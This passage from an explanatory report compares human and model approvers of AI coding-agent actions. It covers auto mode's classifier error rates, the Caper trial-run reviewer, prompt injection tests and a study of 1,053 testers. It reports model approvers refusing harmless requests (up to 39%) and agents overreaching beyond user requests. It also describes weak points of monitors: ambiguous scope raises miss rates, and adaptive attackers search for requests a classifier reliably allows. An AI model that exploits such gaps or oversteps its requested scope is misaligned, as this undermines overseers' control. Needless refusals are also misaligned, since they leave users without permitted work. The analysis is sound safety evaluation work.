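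The 30% figure is weak evidence about the models' judgement, because the narration often left out the harmful part. In at least one case, a harmful and a harmless request had identical narrations, so no approver could have told them apart. The models did well when the narration included the evidence. They refused 96% of requests involving look-alike web addresses from the narration alone, because the agent had repeated the address.

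Most of the 16% comes from the way Kodathala and colleagues wrote the test. To avoid using real content, they filled messages and files with text such as "report placeholder". The card showed this text but the narration didn't, so the models reasonably objected that the agent was about to send a placeholder instead of the report. They gave this reason in 88 of their 103 refusals of harmless cards. The other 15 were all for one request, in which the memo mentioned an earlier credit that the user hadn't mentioned. The 92% in the table is calculated as if, without the placeholder text, the models would have approved every harmful card they refused while mentioning a placeholder. That is unlikely, because most of those refusals also named the real problem.

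Individual models refused between 0% and 39% of the harmless requests. The test included only 11 such requests, written by hand, so it doesn't show which model would make the best approver. But a product that refused even 2% of harmless actions would interrupt an agent several times in a session of a few hundred commands.

The models also failed to give a usable answer 33 times, in some cases because a provider's content filter blocked the reply. An approval gate has to treat a missing answer as a refusal.

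### Commands whose text doesn't show the effect

An approval card that shows the exact shell command may still not show the harm it would do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Shall We Approve?* in which a user asks an agent to clear out old build files and recompile. The agent proposes the same command in two projects, but each project has its own file defining what "clean" means. In one project the command deletes only the build files, and in the other it deletes the source code and its history. A model that reads only the command cannot tell the two cases apart.

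A system called Caper runs the agent's command before approval, in an isolated copy of the workspace without network access. It then gives a model a short report of what happened, including changed files, attempted connections and any passwords or keys the command read. If the model approves, the changes stay. If it refuses, Caper restores the earlier state and gives the agent the reason.

Wu, Chen and colleagues compared Caper with six existing systems on two sets of tasks. The second set hides the harmful behavior in a tool that the command runs, and pairs each dangerous task with a harmless one that uses the same command.

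| Tasks | Harmful outcomes with Caper | Harmful outcomes with the other six |
|---|---|---|
| 682 development tasks with a hidden risk | 6.7% | 14.8% to 21.2% |
| 102 tasks with damage hidden in a tool | 7.8% | 35.3% to 94.1% |

Caper blocked only 1.0% of the harmless twins, while the approvers that relied on text tended to block both twins or neither. The researchers built the second set by extending an earlier benchmark, so it suits Caper's strengths. Each system attempted each task only once. One of the six was auto mode, but it used a different company's model as the classifier, so its result doesn't measure the product Anthropic ships.

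Like the YoloFS filesystem, Caper works only for changes that software can undo, so it can't do a trial run of sending an email or making a payment. Its reviewer also reads earlier tool results and is told to treat them only as evidence. Reading them gives the reviewer context that auto mode's classifier lacks, but it also lets untrusted text reach the model that decides.

### How often auto mode gets it wrong

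Anthropic published error rates for each pass of the classifier:

| | Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 real calls | Overreaching actions missed, of 52 real cases | Data leaks missed, of 1,000 artificial cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second pass removes nearly all the false alarms but also lets through some harmful actions that the first pass caught. The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic calls the 17% figure "the honest number" and concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

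Later tests gave better results. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and it also fell on attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen. In prompt injection tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, no attack succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against those models without auto mode, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop. Results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol show more clearly what a reviewer can add. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's own automatic reviewer, which OpenAI has since updated.

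*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's Cat Wu as saying the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". The 7% miss rate doesn't support a claim that strong, although Apollo designed its attacks to find the classifier's weak points, and real traffic would contain far fewer such attacks.

An independent evaluation, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), was less favourable. It introduced AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for work such as running and maintaining software systems. Each request makes the user's goal clear but leaves open exactly which things the agent may change or how much risk is acceptable. According to Weng's summary, false-negative rates on risky actions were substantial and rose sharply when the scope was ambiguous.

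This result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17% miss rate, because Ji, Li and colleagues deliberately made their tasks ambiguous, while ordinary work includes both ambiguous and clear tasks. But it shows that a single miss rate can't describe the product. Anthropic didn't mention the evaluation in its August announcement four months later.

### A step reserved for a person

Microsoft's ADR 0030, the approval design discussed earlier, lets a model advise but doesn't let its output satisfy an approval stage reserved for a human. Kodathala and colleagues confirmed that the software enforces this rule.

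A model's approval must not count as the user's, because compromising the agent must not be enough to produce that approval. A model approver reads at least the agent's tool call, which untrusted content may have shaped, and often reads more. If its "yes" counted as the user's, an attacker who could mislead both models would have the user's consent without the user knowing. The rule also keeps the record accurate, because an entry for human approval then means that a person answered.

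A rule that requires human approval can't make the person pay attention. Someone who clicks "approve" because the model recommended it meets the requirement but adds nothing to the model's judgement. Critics of such rules can therefore argue that a model that checks each action carefully protects users better than a tired person does.

### A person and a model judging the same commands

The best evidence for that argument is an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 paid testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Auto mode judged the same commands. (The numbers 137 and 110 are calculated from the others.)

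| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode caught 89.0% of the dangerous commands, while the testers caught 13.6%. The testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode had allowed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

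Tiredness explains only part of the gap, because even fresh testers missed most dangerous commands. Testers refused about 17% of them early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

This experiment is more realistic than most because the dangerous request was one among many ordinary ones, but other parts of its design favour the model. The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose. Every dangerous command was obvious, whereas AmPermBench suggests that auto mode has most trouble with unclear cases, where the user may have information the model lacks. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers or the model refused harmless commands, so the comparison covers only how often they approved dangerous ones.

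Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. A model also graded the harm.

In Yan's experiment, the reviewing model flagged all the overreach, and users then approved nearly half of it. Blocking everything the model flagged would have prevented the overreach but also stopped three actions the task required. This comparison covers only 18 decisions by one model, which made each decision once, before the study began.

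Michael and Roesner note that model-based guardrails are vulnerable to adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts the attack to the defence. If a company's classifier is widely used, an attacker who finds a request it reliably allows could try that request on every customer. Individual people don't share this weakness, because they differ in what they notice.

These results support letting a model refuse any action, since a refusal uses nobody's authority and causes at most a delay or an unfinished task. They also support letting it approve routine actions that the user has knowingly delegated and can undo, which people were barely checking. For payments and permanent deletions, a designer can follow both Chrome and ADR 0030 by letting the model refuse first and then asking a person about the actions it didn't refuse. Asking makes sense even though people are not good at spotting dangerous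 commands, because the user may know whether they meant to pay this supplier and loses the money if they didn't.
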